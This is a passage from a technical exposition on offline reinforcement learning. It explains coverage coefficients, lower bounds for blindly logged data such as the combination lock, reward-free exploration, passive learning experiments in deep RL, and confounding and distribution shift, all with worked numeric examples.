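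| new-x | 4.5% | 22.2 | ±0.237 | 22,600 |
| new-y | 0.5% | 200 | ±0.712 | 203,000 |

A margin of ±0.05 requires ln(160)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 1,015, records of the plan itself. Someone who could choose the plan would need to run only that many episodes. Under the same logging policy, only 45 episodes in 1,000 are new-x, so collecting 1,015 of them takes about 22,600 episodes on average. Because the count varies by chance, being 95% sure of getting at least 1,015 takes about 23,700 episodes.

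Chen and colleagues point out that for one-step choices in general, C is one divided by the logging probability of the action, so a log of N records holds about N/C useful ones. The required sample size grows in proportion to C, and error grows with the square root of C. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) proves a sample-size bound that also grows linearly with C for fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a value function to the rewards plus its own previous estimates.

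The values of C in the table are estimates because they use observed shares in place of the true logging probabilities. This hardly matters for usual-x. For new-y, five episodes in 1,000 are consistent with a true share of about 0.16% to 1.16%, so C could be between 86 and 620.

### Covering every policy or only one

The derivation applies to a policy fixed in advance. Searching for the best policy is harder because the choice depends on the same estimates. A single large overestimate can mislead a planner that picks the policy with the highest V_f, and nobody knows beforehand which policy will be overestimated. Jiang and Xie therefore bound the loss using the largest C among all candidate policies, plus a small term for the number of candidates.

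All-policy coverage means that this largest C is finite and reasonably small. Single-policy coverage requires only that one policy, usually the optimal one, have a finite and reasonably small C. On the example log, the all-policy coefficient is 200, which is the C of new-y, and the single-policy coefficient is 22.2, which is the C of the best plan, new-x. Adding policies that mix the four plans at random doesn't change the all-policy coefficient, since a mixture's C is never larger than the largest C among the plans it mixes.

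Single-policy coverage isn't enough for every method, as the planner that chose new-y shows. In the earlier two-action example from Chen and colleagues, picking the action with the highest observed average can also fail however large the log is, even though C for the best action is almost exactly 1. Planners that use lower confidence bounds can work with coverage of a single comparator policy.

Requiring the data to cover every policy can make an easy problem look very hard. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) describes a problem with two actions, where the logging policy nearly always takes the good one. A good policy is easy to find in such data, but C must still be large enough to cover policies that take the bad action.

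Rashidinejad and colleagues built their framework on the single-policy coefficient for this reason. The framework covers both expert data, where the logging policy is already optimal and C is 1, and exploratory data, where every pair has probability at least p and C is at most 1/p. If C is below 2 in a one-step problem, the best action makes up more than half the data, and copying the most common action works very well. On the example log, the most common plan is usual-x, and copying it loses 0.10. To realise that copying is a mistake, the planner would need to know that C for the best plan is 22.2, but it can't determine from the log alone which plan is best.

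All-policy coverage may be impossible in long processes. Suppose each of H steps offers A actions, and every action leads to a new state. This tree has A^H paths, each ending in a different state-action pair. Under any data distribution, the probabilities of these pairs at the last step add up to 1, so at least one pair has probability 1/A^H or less. A policy that follows the path to that pair reaches it with probability 1, so the policy's C is at least A^H. With two actions and 20 steps, this is over a million. Single-policy coverage doesn't have this problem, because a log in which everyone followed the best path would have C = 1 for that path.

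Chen and Jiang prove that, without restrictions on the dynamics, no data distribution, however favourable, can reduce the required number of samples to a polynomial, so the difficulty comes from the process rather than a poor choice of data.

Coverability, a term from Xie and colleagues, is the smallest all-policy C that any data distribution could achieve. It is never more than the number of state-action pairs, because data spread evenly over all the pairs would keep C at or below that number. In the running example, coverability is 4. The four plans end in four different pairs, so at least one of those pairs has no more than a quarter of the data at the last step, and C can't be below 4. A log with 250 episodes of each plan would reach C = 4 for all of them. The actual log has a C of 200, which is 50 times as high.

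Coverability can be small even when there are very many states. A video game may produce millions of screen images from a few hidden situations, and coverability then depends on the number of hidden situations. Coverability can also be small when the transition probabilities have low rank, meaning that a few factors determine them. Jiang and Xie note that with rank d and A actions, some data distribution has an all-policy C of at most Ad. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) described low rank as the only general structure then known to make all-policy coverage possible. These results only establish that a good data distribution exists, and the logged data may come from a very different one.

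### Tighter measures of coverage

The largest ratio depends only on the worst pair, even if the policy rarely visits it. Suppose a policy chooses usual-x 90% of the time and new-y 10%. Its largest ratio is 0.10/0.005 = 20, but new-y contributes only a tenth of the policy's value, so a poor estimate of it has a limited effect.

Averaging the squared ratio over the data takes this into account. The average, Σ (d^π)²/d^D, is never larger than C. For this policy it is 0.9²/0.9 + 0.1²/0.005 = 2.9. If all outcomes are equally variable, the 1,000 logged episodes estimate the policy's value as precisely as about 345 direct trials of it (1,000/2.9). Dividing by the largest ratio instead would give only 50. *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines single-policy coverage with a squared measure of this kind.

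*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead caps the numerator, the policy's occupancy, at 1/S, where S is the number of states. Suppose there are 1,000 states and the best policy spends half its time at one state-action pair that makes up 0.5% of the data. The ordinary ratio for that pair is 100, and the capped ratio is 0.2. Many bounds for problems with finitely many states still hold with the capped version, so even a pair the policy visits often needs only a share of the data of order 1/S.

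Further gains come from the class of value functions. The derivation used C only to compare the squared Bellman error under the policy with the squared Bellman error on the data. If all functions in the class have a similar shape, their errors cannot be concentrated on one unlogged pair. The largest ratio of squared errors within the class can therefore replace C:

C_sq = max over f in F of E_{d^π}[e_f²] / E_{d^D}[e_f²].

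A separate one-step example shows how much this can help. A log contains two doses of a drug, 0 and 2, in equal numbers. The policy gives dose 1, which is not in the log, so the density ratio is infinite. Assume, however, that the success rate is a straight line in the dose. The features of a dose are then φ = (1, dose), and the data enter through the feature covariance Σ_D, the average of φφᵀ over the log:

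Σ_D = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], with inverse [[2, −1], [−1, 1]].

For a policy that gives a single dose, the coverage measure is φᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ. At dose 1, this is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, as good as if every record in the log were at dose 1. The line's estimate of the success rate there is the average of the rates at doses 0 and 2, which uses every record. The measure rises to 10 at dose 4 and 82 at dose 10, because the planner has to extend the line far beyond the data, and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance.

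For policies that use several doses, there are two versions. The feature-covariance version compares the policy's covariance Σ_π with Σ_D in whichever direction is worst, and equals the largest eigenvalue of Σ_D⁻¹Σ_π. The mean-feature version needs coverage of only one direction, the policy's average feature vector:

C_mean = (E_{d^π}[φ])ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ (E_{d^π}[φ]).

A policy that gives dose 0 to half the patients and dose 4 to the rest has an average dose of 2. Its mean-feature coverage is 2, and its feature-covariance coverage is about 5.2. Mean-feature coverage is enough for estimating the policy's average success rate, since an error in the slope at dose 4 affects only half the patients. A planner who wants the fitted function to be accurate at each dose needs feature-covariance coverage.

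The straight line fills in what the records lack. If success rates are 0.30 at dose 0 and 0.50 at dose 2, the line gives 0.40 at dose 1. The true rate there could be 0.10, and we could not detect the error from the log.

With several steps, the linear versions also need Bellman completeness. In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) work out what replaces them when the class contains Q^π but isn't complete. They study a standard method that solves a linear equation for the feature weights. Its error depends on how the average features evolve under the best linear prediction of the next step's features, rather than in the real process. Under Bellman completeness, the predicted and real averages agree, and the resulting coverage measure reduces to the mean-feature version. With one indicator feature per state-action pair,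 it reduces to the average squared ratio. Without completeness, the predicted features can grow without limit even though the real averages stay bounded.

### What a planner can compute

C compares the policy's occupancy with the data distribution. The planner can estimate the data distribution by counting if there are few pairs. The policy's occupancy is harder to estimate. The policy determines it completely in a one-step problem, but in a longer one it also depends on the transition probabilities, which the planner doesn't know. Jiang and Xie conclude that C is generally inaccessible outside the one-step case. C was easy to compute for the example log only because "new" always leads to "after new".

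Computing the occupancy from transitions estimated from the log can fail without warning. Suppose that 1% of "new" choices lead to a complication that needs its own decision. The log has 50 episodes with "new", and the probability that none of them includes the complication is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. If none does, the estimated model leaves the complication out, and the estimated C for new-x stays at 22.2. But the true C is infinite if the policy would respond to the complication with an action that the logging policy never takes.

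Another problem with single-policy coverage is that it usually refers to the optimal policy, which the planner is still trying to find. On the example log, the coefficient is 1.1, 20, 22.2 or 200, depending on which plan is best. Some theorems take the coefficient as given. For example, *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) assumes that the learner knows an upper bound on it.

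Other papers replace the unknown quantity with something computable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) averages a coverage coefficient over a posterior distribution on models. This requires less of the data than the usual definitions, but if the posterior gives the true model little weight, the average can be small even when the coefficient under that model is large. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) substitutes a computable reference distribution for the optimal policy's occupancy and measures the resulting loss. That loss is finite only if the reference distribution covers every feature direction that the optimal policy uses, which again depends on the unknown policy.

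The most practical option is to choose a policy and compute coverage for it alone. Amortila and colleagues give a version of their measure that uses only the log, the features, the policy and the distribution of starting states. Their error bound has the same form as the one derived above, with this computed number in place of C and the number of features d in place of log |F|. The bound assumes that the policy's value function is linear in the features, and the coverage number doesn't test that assumption.

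### Proxies and how they mislead

Practitioners often rely on simpler checks. Each one is useful, but each can also give the wrong impression.

**Visit counts** are the most direct measure of coverage. They must count state-action pairs, because separate totals for states and actions can hide a missing combination. In the example log, 50 episodes have "new" and 55 have y, but only five have both. When states include many measurements, almost every state occurs just once, so raw counts are useless. Grouping similar states makes the counts useful again, but may merge cases in which the same action has different effects. Counts also overstate the evidence when records depend on one another, for example when one clinician chose and carried out the action in all 45 new-x episodes.

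**Action probabilities** show how often the logging policy took the action that the new policy would take in the same state. After "new", the log has x in 45 of 50 cases, which gives a ratio of only 1.1. This ratio does not account for how rarely the log reaches "after new". Multiplying it by the first step's ratio of 20 gives the full ratio of 22.2. The problem gets worse as the number of steps grows. In a tree with two actions, a logging policy that chooses by coin toss gives each action a probability of 0.5, yet after ten steps each path has only 1 in 1,024 of the records.

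**Support checks** test whether the log contains each pair the policy would visit at least once. New-y passes with its five episodes. A failed check is also hard to interpret, because a pair absent from 1,000 independent records could still have a probability as high as 0.3%, so C may be anything from about 330 to infinity. With a continuous action such as a dose, nearly every exact value is missing from the log, even where a smooth model could safely fill the gap.

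**The smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance** measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least. A value far from zero, together with a limit on the size of the features, bounds the linear coverage measures for every policy. Requiring such a value is too strict for a policy that doesn't use that direction. With one indicator feature per pair, the smallest eigenvalue is the probability of the rarest pair. At the second step of the example log, it is 0.005 because of new-y, even when only usual-x matters.

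The smallest eigenvalue also depends on the units. In the dose example it is about 0.38, but if the same doses are recorded in a unit 1,000 times larger, it falls to about 0.000001, although the records contain the same information. The mean-feature measure for dose 1 is still 1. Amortila and colleagues raise the same objection to a related quantity, the smallest singular value of the matrix in their linear equation, and add that this value ignores the distribution of starting states.

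**Ridge leverage scores**, which Steier recommends along with estimated density ratios, are closer to the quantity in the bounds. The score for features φ that a policy would meet is φᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹φ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable but can hide a complete lack of data. Suppose every patient in the log received dose 2, so the slope of the line is impossible to estimate. With λ = 1, dose 2 and dose 0 both score 0.83, even though nobody received dose 0. With λ = 0.01, their scores are about 1 and 80. Recomputing the scores with several values of λ can reveal such gaps, because a score that keeps rising as λ shrinks comes from a direction in which the log has no data.

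## How the method of collection limits coverage

Visit counts and ridge leverage scores describe an existing log, but how good its coverage can be depends on how the records were collected. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares sampling chosen state-action pairs from a simulator with recording the episodes of a logging policy fixed in advance. The required number of samples grows polynomially with the size of the problem when a simulator is used, but can grow exponentially with a logging policy, even if that policy is the best one a person could choose before knowing the MDP.

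### Sampling chosen pairs with a simulator

A planner with a simulator can draw the same number of next states for every pair, which keeps C at or below SA for every policy. Ignoring logarithms, about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) draws per pair are then enough for a gap of at most ε, or

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

draws in total. The planner only has to estimate the transition probabilities from the draws and solve the resulting model. Xiao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order, even if the policy only has to be good from one known starting distribution.

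The proof relies on at least one of the SA state-action pairs receiving no more than 1/(SA) of the samples. It compares two environments that differ only in the probability p that this pair's action keeps the process in its current state, which gives a reward of 1 per step. The expected total discounted reward is 1/(1 − γp). With γ = 0.95, raising p from 0.95 to 0.96 increases that total from 10.3 to 11.4. Telling the two probabilities apart with a 5% chance of error takes about 4,600 records of the pair. Because the pair that matters isn't known beforehand, a problem with 21 states and two actions needs that many records for each of its 42 pairs, or about 195,000 altogether.

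The cube comes from the same calculation. When γ is close to 1, a difference of ε in value corresponds to a difference of order ε(1 − γ)² in p, and the outcome "stay or leave" has a variance of order 1 − γ. Dividing the variance by the squared difference gives the number of records needed, which is of order 1/((1 − γ)³ε²).

### The combination lock

Without a simulator, records come from following some policy from the start of each episode. Xiao and colleagues assume that someone chooses this logging policy without any knowledge of the MDP, and that its actions depend only on the current state. This "blind" logging fits a new process in which stakeholders must approve the data collection before it begins. For episodes of H steps, they prove that every method needs on the order of

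A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

episodes in the worst case. The proof builds a combination lock around whichever logging policy was chosen:

1. In each state, the correct action is the one that the logging policy takes least often. The logging policy therefore takes it with probability at most 1/A.
2. H states form a chain. The correct action leads to the next state in the chain, and every other action leads to a trap state with no exit.
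3. All rewards are zero except for the correct action in the last state of the chain. Its reward is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 2ε in one environment and −2ε in the other.

A policy that opens the lock with probability q has value 2εq in the first environment and −2εq in the second. The best possible values are 2ε and 0, so the policy falls short by 2ε(1 − q) and 2εq respectively. These gaps add up to 2ε, so every policy falls short by at least ε in at least one environment.

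Only records of the final correct action can distinguish the environments, and an episode contains such a record with probability at most 1/A^H. Each one contributes 8ε² to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how well data separate two distributions. After m episodes the total is at most 8ε²m/A^H, and an inequality due to Bretagnolle and Huber implies that the planner fails in at least one environment with probability at least

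¼ · exp(−8ε²m / A^H).

To bring this below δ, the log must have more than A^H · ln(1/(4δ)) / (8ε²) episodes.

With two actions and 20 steps, the lock needs 20 states in the chain plus the trap, so S = 21. The factor A^H is then 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the planner needs at least 21 million episodes. If the logging policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability at each step, there is a 91% chance that no episode in a log of 100,000 reaches the final reward.

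The exponent is the smaller of S − 1 and H because a chain can't be longer than the number of states available. With five states and two actions, A^min(S−1, H) is at most 16, however long the episodes are. The bound therefore grows exponentially only when the number of states and the number of steps grow together. The same construction works with d features in place of S states, so describing the states by features doesn't remove the difficulty. Andrea Zanette had earlier proved a related separation between passive and active learning under linear function approximation.

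If the combination is random, no blind logging policy can play it with an average probability above 1/2²⁰, because the probabilities that a policy plays each of the 2²⁰ combinations add up to 1. This limit holds even when nobody has picked the combination to defeat a particular policy.

### Uniform logging, warm starts and average rewards

If nothing is known about the environment, a logging policy that chooses actions uniformly at random gives the best worst-case coverage. Any other policy takes some action with probability below 1/A in some state, and the lock's combination may require that action. If the logging policy splits its choices 60/40 in every state, the least likely combination occurs once in 91 million episodes, compared with once in a million under uniform choice.

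Uniform logging also limits C to at most A^H over H steps. A uniform policy takes any given sequence of t actions with probability 1/A^t, so another policy can reach a state-action pair at step t at most A^t times as often. When H is less than S, this limit matches the exponential factor in the lower bound. Xiao and colleagues prove that, in that case, fitting a model to uniformly logged data and planning with it takes only polynomially more episodes than the lower bound.

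In the running example, logging with actions chosen uniformly at random would on average produce the evenly split log. That log has a C of 4, which equals A^H with A = 2 actions and H = 2 steps.

Starting from a good logging policy does not help in the worst case, because a policy can be close to the best in value without visiting the same pairs as a better one. In the lock example, the best possible value is at most 2ε, so a policy that almost never opens the lock has a value close to 0 and is already within about 2ε of the optimum. Reducing the possible gap to ε still takes exponentially many episodes. In the running example, which is a milder case, usual-x is only 0.10 below the best plan, but a log made up entirely of usual-x would have an infinite C for new-x.

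When a policy is measured by its long-run average reward per step, Xiao and colleagues prove that no finite number of blindly logged records is enough for every MDP. They change the lock so that its last state leads to a permanent reward state with probability p and back to the start otherwise. The best policy eventually reaches the reward state however small p is, and the delay doesn't affect its long-run average. But the number of records needed grows like 1/p, and p can be arbitrarily small.

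*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) proves a finite guarantee under different assumptions. It considers MDPs in which some policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, which rules out the trap. Let μ(s) be the long-run share of time the best policy spends in state s, and T its expected time to reach a central state from the worst starting point. If each state has at least about mμ(s) + T² records of the best policy's action, the gap is of order √(S·h/m). Here h is the most that changing the starting state can change the total reward the best policy earns above or below its long-run average.

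The T² term requires records even from transient states, which the best policy passes through and never revisits. These states have μ(s) = 0, so a coverage measure based only on long-run behaviour leaves them out. Zurek and colleagues prove that planning can fail even with unlimited data if the data cover only the long-run distribution, because the planner may have no data on how to reach those states. However, the amount of data needed from transient states stays bounded as m grows.

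### Why guarantees that assume a small C still hold

Guarantees for offline planning often require a number of records proportional to C. The lock is consistent with these guarantees because its C is huge. Under uniform logging, the policy that opens a 20-step lock has a C of 2²⁰, so only about one episode in a million is useful for evaluating it. The lower bound means that no logging policy chosen without knowledge of the MDP can ensure a small C in every MDP.

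A distribution with good coverage exists even for the lock. At each step, the process can only be in the current state of the chain or in the trap, so there are four possible state-action pairs. Data spread evenly over them would have a C of 4 for every policy. Someone who knew the combination could also design a single logging policy with good coverage. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, describe such a policy for general MDPs. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of its visit probabilities over all pairs and steps. For any other policy, the ratios of that policy's visit probabilities to the logging policy's add up to at most SAH, which limits C to 840 in a 20-step lock. Finding the logging policy requires the transition probabilities, which a blind collector doesn't have.

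Historical logs often record the choices of clinicians and operators who know something about their processes. These choices may visit useful state-action pairs far more often than random ones would. The coverage then comes from their knowledge, and a theorem that assumes a small C relies on that knowledge having been good enough.

### Collecting data adaptively

A collector who can change the policy between episodes can learn the lock's combination by trial and error. If the collector knows that there are two actions and that transitions are deterministic, a wrong action in any state reveals the correct one. The collector therefore reaches the last state after at most 19 failed episodes. If ε = 0.1, another 68 trials of the final action are enough to distinguish a mean reward of 0.2 from −0.2 with a 5% chance of error. Both steps together take about 90 episodes, compared with at least 21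 million under blind logging.

Reward-free exploration extends this idea to general MDPs. The collector explores interactively without seeing any rewards, then has to plan offline for whatever reward function it receives. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that takes each state and step in turn, sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and runs an online learner to find policies that get there. It then collects the final dataset by picking randomly among all these policies.

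The algorithm can ignore states that are hard to reach under any policy. If no policy reaches a given state at a given step with probability above ε/(2SH²), that state-step pair can be ignored. There are at most SH such pairs, and each affects the return by at most H when reached, so together they change a policy's value by at most ε/2. For every other state and step, the probability that any policy reaches the state and takes a given action is at most 2SAH times the probability under the data distribution. For the 20-step lock, this bound is 1,680, whereas the ratio can be about a million under uniform logging. The method uses about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and terms that matter less for small ε.

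Later work reduced this to H³S²A/ε², and Ridel and Cohen prove that no algorithm can improve on that order when transition probabilities may change from step to step. If the planner must handle only a polynomial number of reward functions, fixed independently of the data, the bound falls by a factor of S. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) achieves H³SA/ε² by designing data collection for offline planning. The method estimates which states different policies visit, chooses a mixture of policies to minimise a quantity that governs offline error, and collects the final dataset with that mixture.

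The table compares these rates for two actions and S = H + 1, leaving out the 1/ε² factor, constants and logarithms. For the simulator, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H.

| Method of collection | Rate | H = 20 | H = 40 | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind logging policy | A^H | 1.05 million | 1.1 trillion | Episodes |
| Adaptive, any reward function | S²AH³ | 7.1 million | 215 million | Episodes |
| Adaptive, polynomially many reward functions | SAH³ | 336,000 | 5.2 million | Episodes |
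| Simulator | SA/(1 − γ)³ | 336,000 | 5.2 million | Single transitions |

Doubling the horizon multiplies the blind figure by about a million and the adaptive figures by 16 to 30, but at H = 20 the bound for arbitrary rewards is larger than the blind one. The omitted terms can also be very large. Li and colleagues' bound includes a term of S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε, which is about 200 trillion/ε at H = 20. Ridel and Cohen reduce it to S²AH⁴/ε, or about 141 million/ε, by replacing many separate runs of an online learner with a single run. These bounds cover the hardest MDPs, and an easier one may need far fewer episodes, such as the 90 for the lock.

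Adaptive collection can also exploit structure. Xie and colleagues prove that an online learner has regret of order H√(C_cov · K · log |F|), up to logarithmic factors, when the total reward per episode is at most 1 and its function class F satisfies Bellman completeness. K is the number of episodes, and C_cov is coverability, the smallest all-policy C that any data distribution could achieve. The learner doesn't need to know which distribution achieves it. They also show that the existence of a distribution covering only the best policy is not enough for efficient online learning, although data from such a distribution can be enough for an offline planner.

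This helps only when the planner can still influence how the data are collected, for example by revising the logging policy between phases of a study.

### Passive learning from another network's data

The lower bound concerns information missing from the records. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) showed that neural networks could also fail to learn from data that were sufficient for another network with the same architecture. The experiment trained pairs of networks on Atari video games. The active network played the game and learned from the results. The passive network received the same batches in the same order but never chose an action during training. Only the initial random weights differed. The learning method was Double DQN, which estimates Q* and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

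The passive network generally performed much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks ranked different actions highest in over 75% of states on average across 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated some action values, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

Ostrovski and colleagues then tested possible causes of the performance gap between the passive and active networks. Q-learning uses its own estimates of later values as training targets, so errors can compound. Giving the passive network the active network's targets removed the overestimation but closed only a small part of the gap. More training updates made the passive network worse, which rules out too little training as the cause.

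In another version, both networks began the passive phase with the same trained weights. The active network stopped learning but continued to play, and the passive network trained on the resulting data. The passive network's performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though the data came from the policy it started with. Its performance also collapsed when it was trained only to predict the total rewards observed, without using its own estimates as targets. Its predictions were accurate for the logged actions, but it overestimated some rare actions and then chose them. This is the same mistake as choosing new-y in the example log, except that the errors come from how the network generalises as well as from chance.

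The passive network came closer to the active network's performance when the active network took more random actions. Having the game itself randomly repeat actions had little effect, since this added no new actions to the records. A larger store of past games slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Training on a fixed store of games from many stages of learning also led to collapse, but more slowly than training on an unlimited stream from one frozen policy. For a planner, the number of records can matter less than the variety of policies that produced them. Replacing 10% to 20% of the training data with the passive network's own games substantially reduced the gap between the two networks, and a 50/50 mix eliminated it.

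These experiments used a method with no safeguard against poorly covered actions, so they do not show that every offline method fails this way. Xiao and colleagues point out that, for methods with safeguards, most of the promising results they examined used logs from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data favour methods that stay close to the logged actions, so the results may not carry over to logs from less competent or more varied policies.

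### Long horizons with broad coverage

More recent experiments use larger and more varied logs. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to one billion transitions for each of four simulated robotics tasks, about 1,000 times the usual size of an offline dataset. Scripts collected the data by moving cubes at random, pressing random buttons or wandering through a maze. The planner later had to reach specified goals. Park and colleagues removed goals that would require generalising beyond the data and gave the methods exact measurements instead of images. To check coverage, they confirmed that data from the same scripts were enough for near-perfect performance on versions of the tasks with fewer objects.

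Four methods were tested on four tasks. One method imitates logged actions, and the other three also learn values. None solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. Success rates often stopped improving well below 100%. Making one method's networks up to 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve them.

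Park and colleagues attribute much of this to the number of steps. They isolate the effect in another combination lock, where a wrong action returns the learner to the start instead of trapping it. The dataset covers every state and action evenly, so no information is missing. They ran two versions of Q-learning on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. The standard version estimates an action's value from one observed reward plus its estimate for the next state. The 64-step version adds up 64 observed rewards before using an estimate, so on a lock of 4,096 states it passes information back through about 64 estimates instead of 4,096.

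The standard version's performance fell faster as the lock grew. Both versions fitted their own training targets about equally well, but the standard version's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Training error can therefore be small even when the error in value is large, because each estimate may agree with the next one while both are wrong.

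Using multi-step rewards also improved results on the robotics tasks, as did splitting the policy into one part that chooses an intermediate goal and another that chooses actions to reach it. SHARSA, which combines both ideas, was the only method to achieve non-trivial success on all four tasks, but no method mastered all of them. Multi-step rewards credit an action with whatever the logging policy did over the next n steps, so the estimates are reliable only if the logged behaviour is close to optimal over those steps.

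## Whether the records represent the setting where the policy will run

The coverage bounds assume that the records come from the same MDP in which the policy will act. When that assumption fails, the error in a policy's estimated value has two parts:

error ≲ constant · √(C/n) + b.

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of records n grows. The second part, b, is the difference between what the log would show with unlimited data and what will happen after deployment. b does not depend on n, so a large log can give a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

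### Hidden reasons for the logged actions

Clinicians often act on things that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks. If such a factor also affects the outcome, it is an unobserved confounder, and the log mixes its effect with the effect of the treatment.

Suppose a new log of 1,000 episodes contains only usual-x and new-x, 500 of each. Half of all cases are mild and half are severe, but the log doesn't record which. The decision makers gave new-x to 400 of the 500 severe cases and 100 of the 500 mild ones.

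| Plan | Success rate, mild | Success rate, severe | True overall rate | Rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual-x | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| new-x | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

New-x is better by 0.10 in both groups but looks worse by 0.14 overall. Coverage is as good as it can be with two plans (C = 2 for each), and a million episodes logged the same way would still give 0.72 and 0.58.

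*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) gives the exact correction. It weights each record by π(a|s)/π(a|s, u), the logging probability of the action given the recorded state divided by its probability given both that state and the hidden factor u. For new-x, the weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for mild cases and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for severe ones. The log's new-x records are 20% mild and 80% severe, so the corrected rate is 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.50 = 0.70. A planner can't calculate these weights because u is missing from the log.

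Sensitivity analysis puts an assumed limit on the weights instead. In the version that Bruns-Smith and Zhou use, knowing u changes the odds of an action by at most a factor of Λ in either direction. The weight then lies between

α = π + (1 − π)/Λ and β = π + Λ(1 − π),

where π is the action's logging probability given the recorded state. The weights must also average 1. For an observed success rate p, the lowest possible true rate is therefore the larger of αp and 1 − β(1 − p), and the highest is the smaller of βp and 1 − α(1 − p).

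| Assumed Λ | usual-x | new-x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.83 | 0.36 to 0.74 |

The two ranges meet at Λ = 1.5, so any stronger confounding could reverse the ranking. The true Λ in the example is 4, and only the ranges in the last row contain both true rates. More records don't narrow these ranges. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) proves that its estimates converge to the limits of the range as confounded data accumulate. Without any limit on the confounding, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad, according to *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022).

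A planner can choose the policy with the highest lower limit, an approach that *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) calls confounding-robust policy learning. In the example, this picks usual-x in every row, which is the wrong plan. The method protects against the worst case but can't recover unrecorded information.

The range is widest for rare actions, because α and β move further from 1 as π falls. If we treat each plan in the original log of 1,000 episodes as a single choice and assume Λ = 2, the range is 0.58 to 0.63 for usual-x, which has 90% of the episodes, and 0.44 to 0.85 for new-x, which has 4.5%.

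Confounding at every step biases a value estimate much more than confounding at one step. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2020) describes a process in which a hidden coin toss decides the outcome and the actions have no effect, so every policy has a true value of 0.50. The coin also makes one action slightly more likely at each step, for example 59% after heads and 41% after tails. Even with unlimited data, the estimated value of always taking that action is 0.59 for one step, 0.86 for five and 0.97 for ten.

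The problem is more manageable if only one decision is confounded. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis care in which unrecorded conditions affected only the first choice, whether to give antibiotics. They measured confounding by Γ, the largest factor by which the odds of an action can differ between two values of the hidden variable, and generated the data with Γ = 5. Their bounds separated the better policy from the worse one up to an assumed Γ of 5.6. A simpler bound, which rescales each return by Γ, stopped separating them at 1.75.

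Analysts can't tell from the log alone how strong the confounding is. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the predicted odds of the logged actions change. If smoking status is the strongest recorded influence and changes the odds threefold, an analyst who doubts that anything unrecorded matters more could set Λ = 3. The choice of Λ is still a judgement, and the people who made the decisions are well placed to check it. Steier recommends collecting data on the missing factor when the resulting range is wide.

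The robust method helped only partly in a simulation by Bruns-Smith and Zhou. A hidden factor made an aggressive treatment look best, and ordinary fitted Q-iteration learned a policy worth −2.34 over five steps. The robust version with Λ = 4 reached −1.82, while always choosing the moderate treatment would have scored 0.

### Conditions that change after logging

An accurate log of the past can still lead to a poor choice of policy, because equipment, staff and patients change. Suppose new-x relies on a supplier that changes after the log ends, and its true success rate drops from 0.70 to 0.55. A longer log would give a more accurate estimate of the old rate, but the planner would still choose new-x, whose success rate is now 0.05 lower than that of usual-x.

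The equation for prediction error from the online proofs also gives a bound here, since it holds for any two models. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and doesn't change, but the probability of any set of next states can change by up to η. A change at step h affects only the H − h rewards that follow, so the value of any policy changes by at most

Δ = η · H(H − 1)/2.

After the change, the chosen policy may be worth up to Δ less and the best policy up to Δ more, so the gap between them grows by at most 2Δ. With 20 steps and η = 0.01, Δ is 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 20. More records can reduce the original gap but not Δ, which grows with the square of the horizon.

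A robust MDP builds possible changes into the plan. It replaces each estimated transition distribution with a set 𝒫(s, a) of distributions and plans for the worst one:

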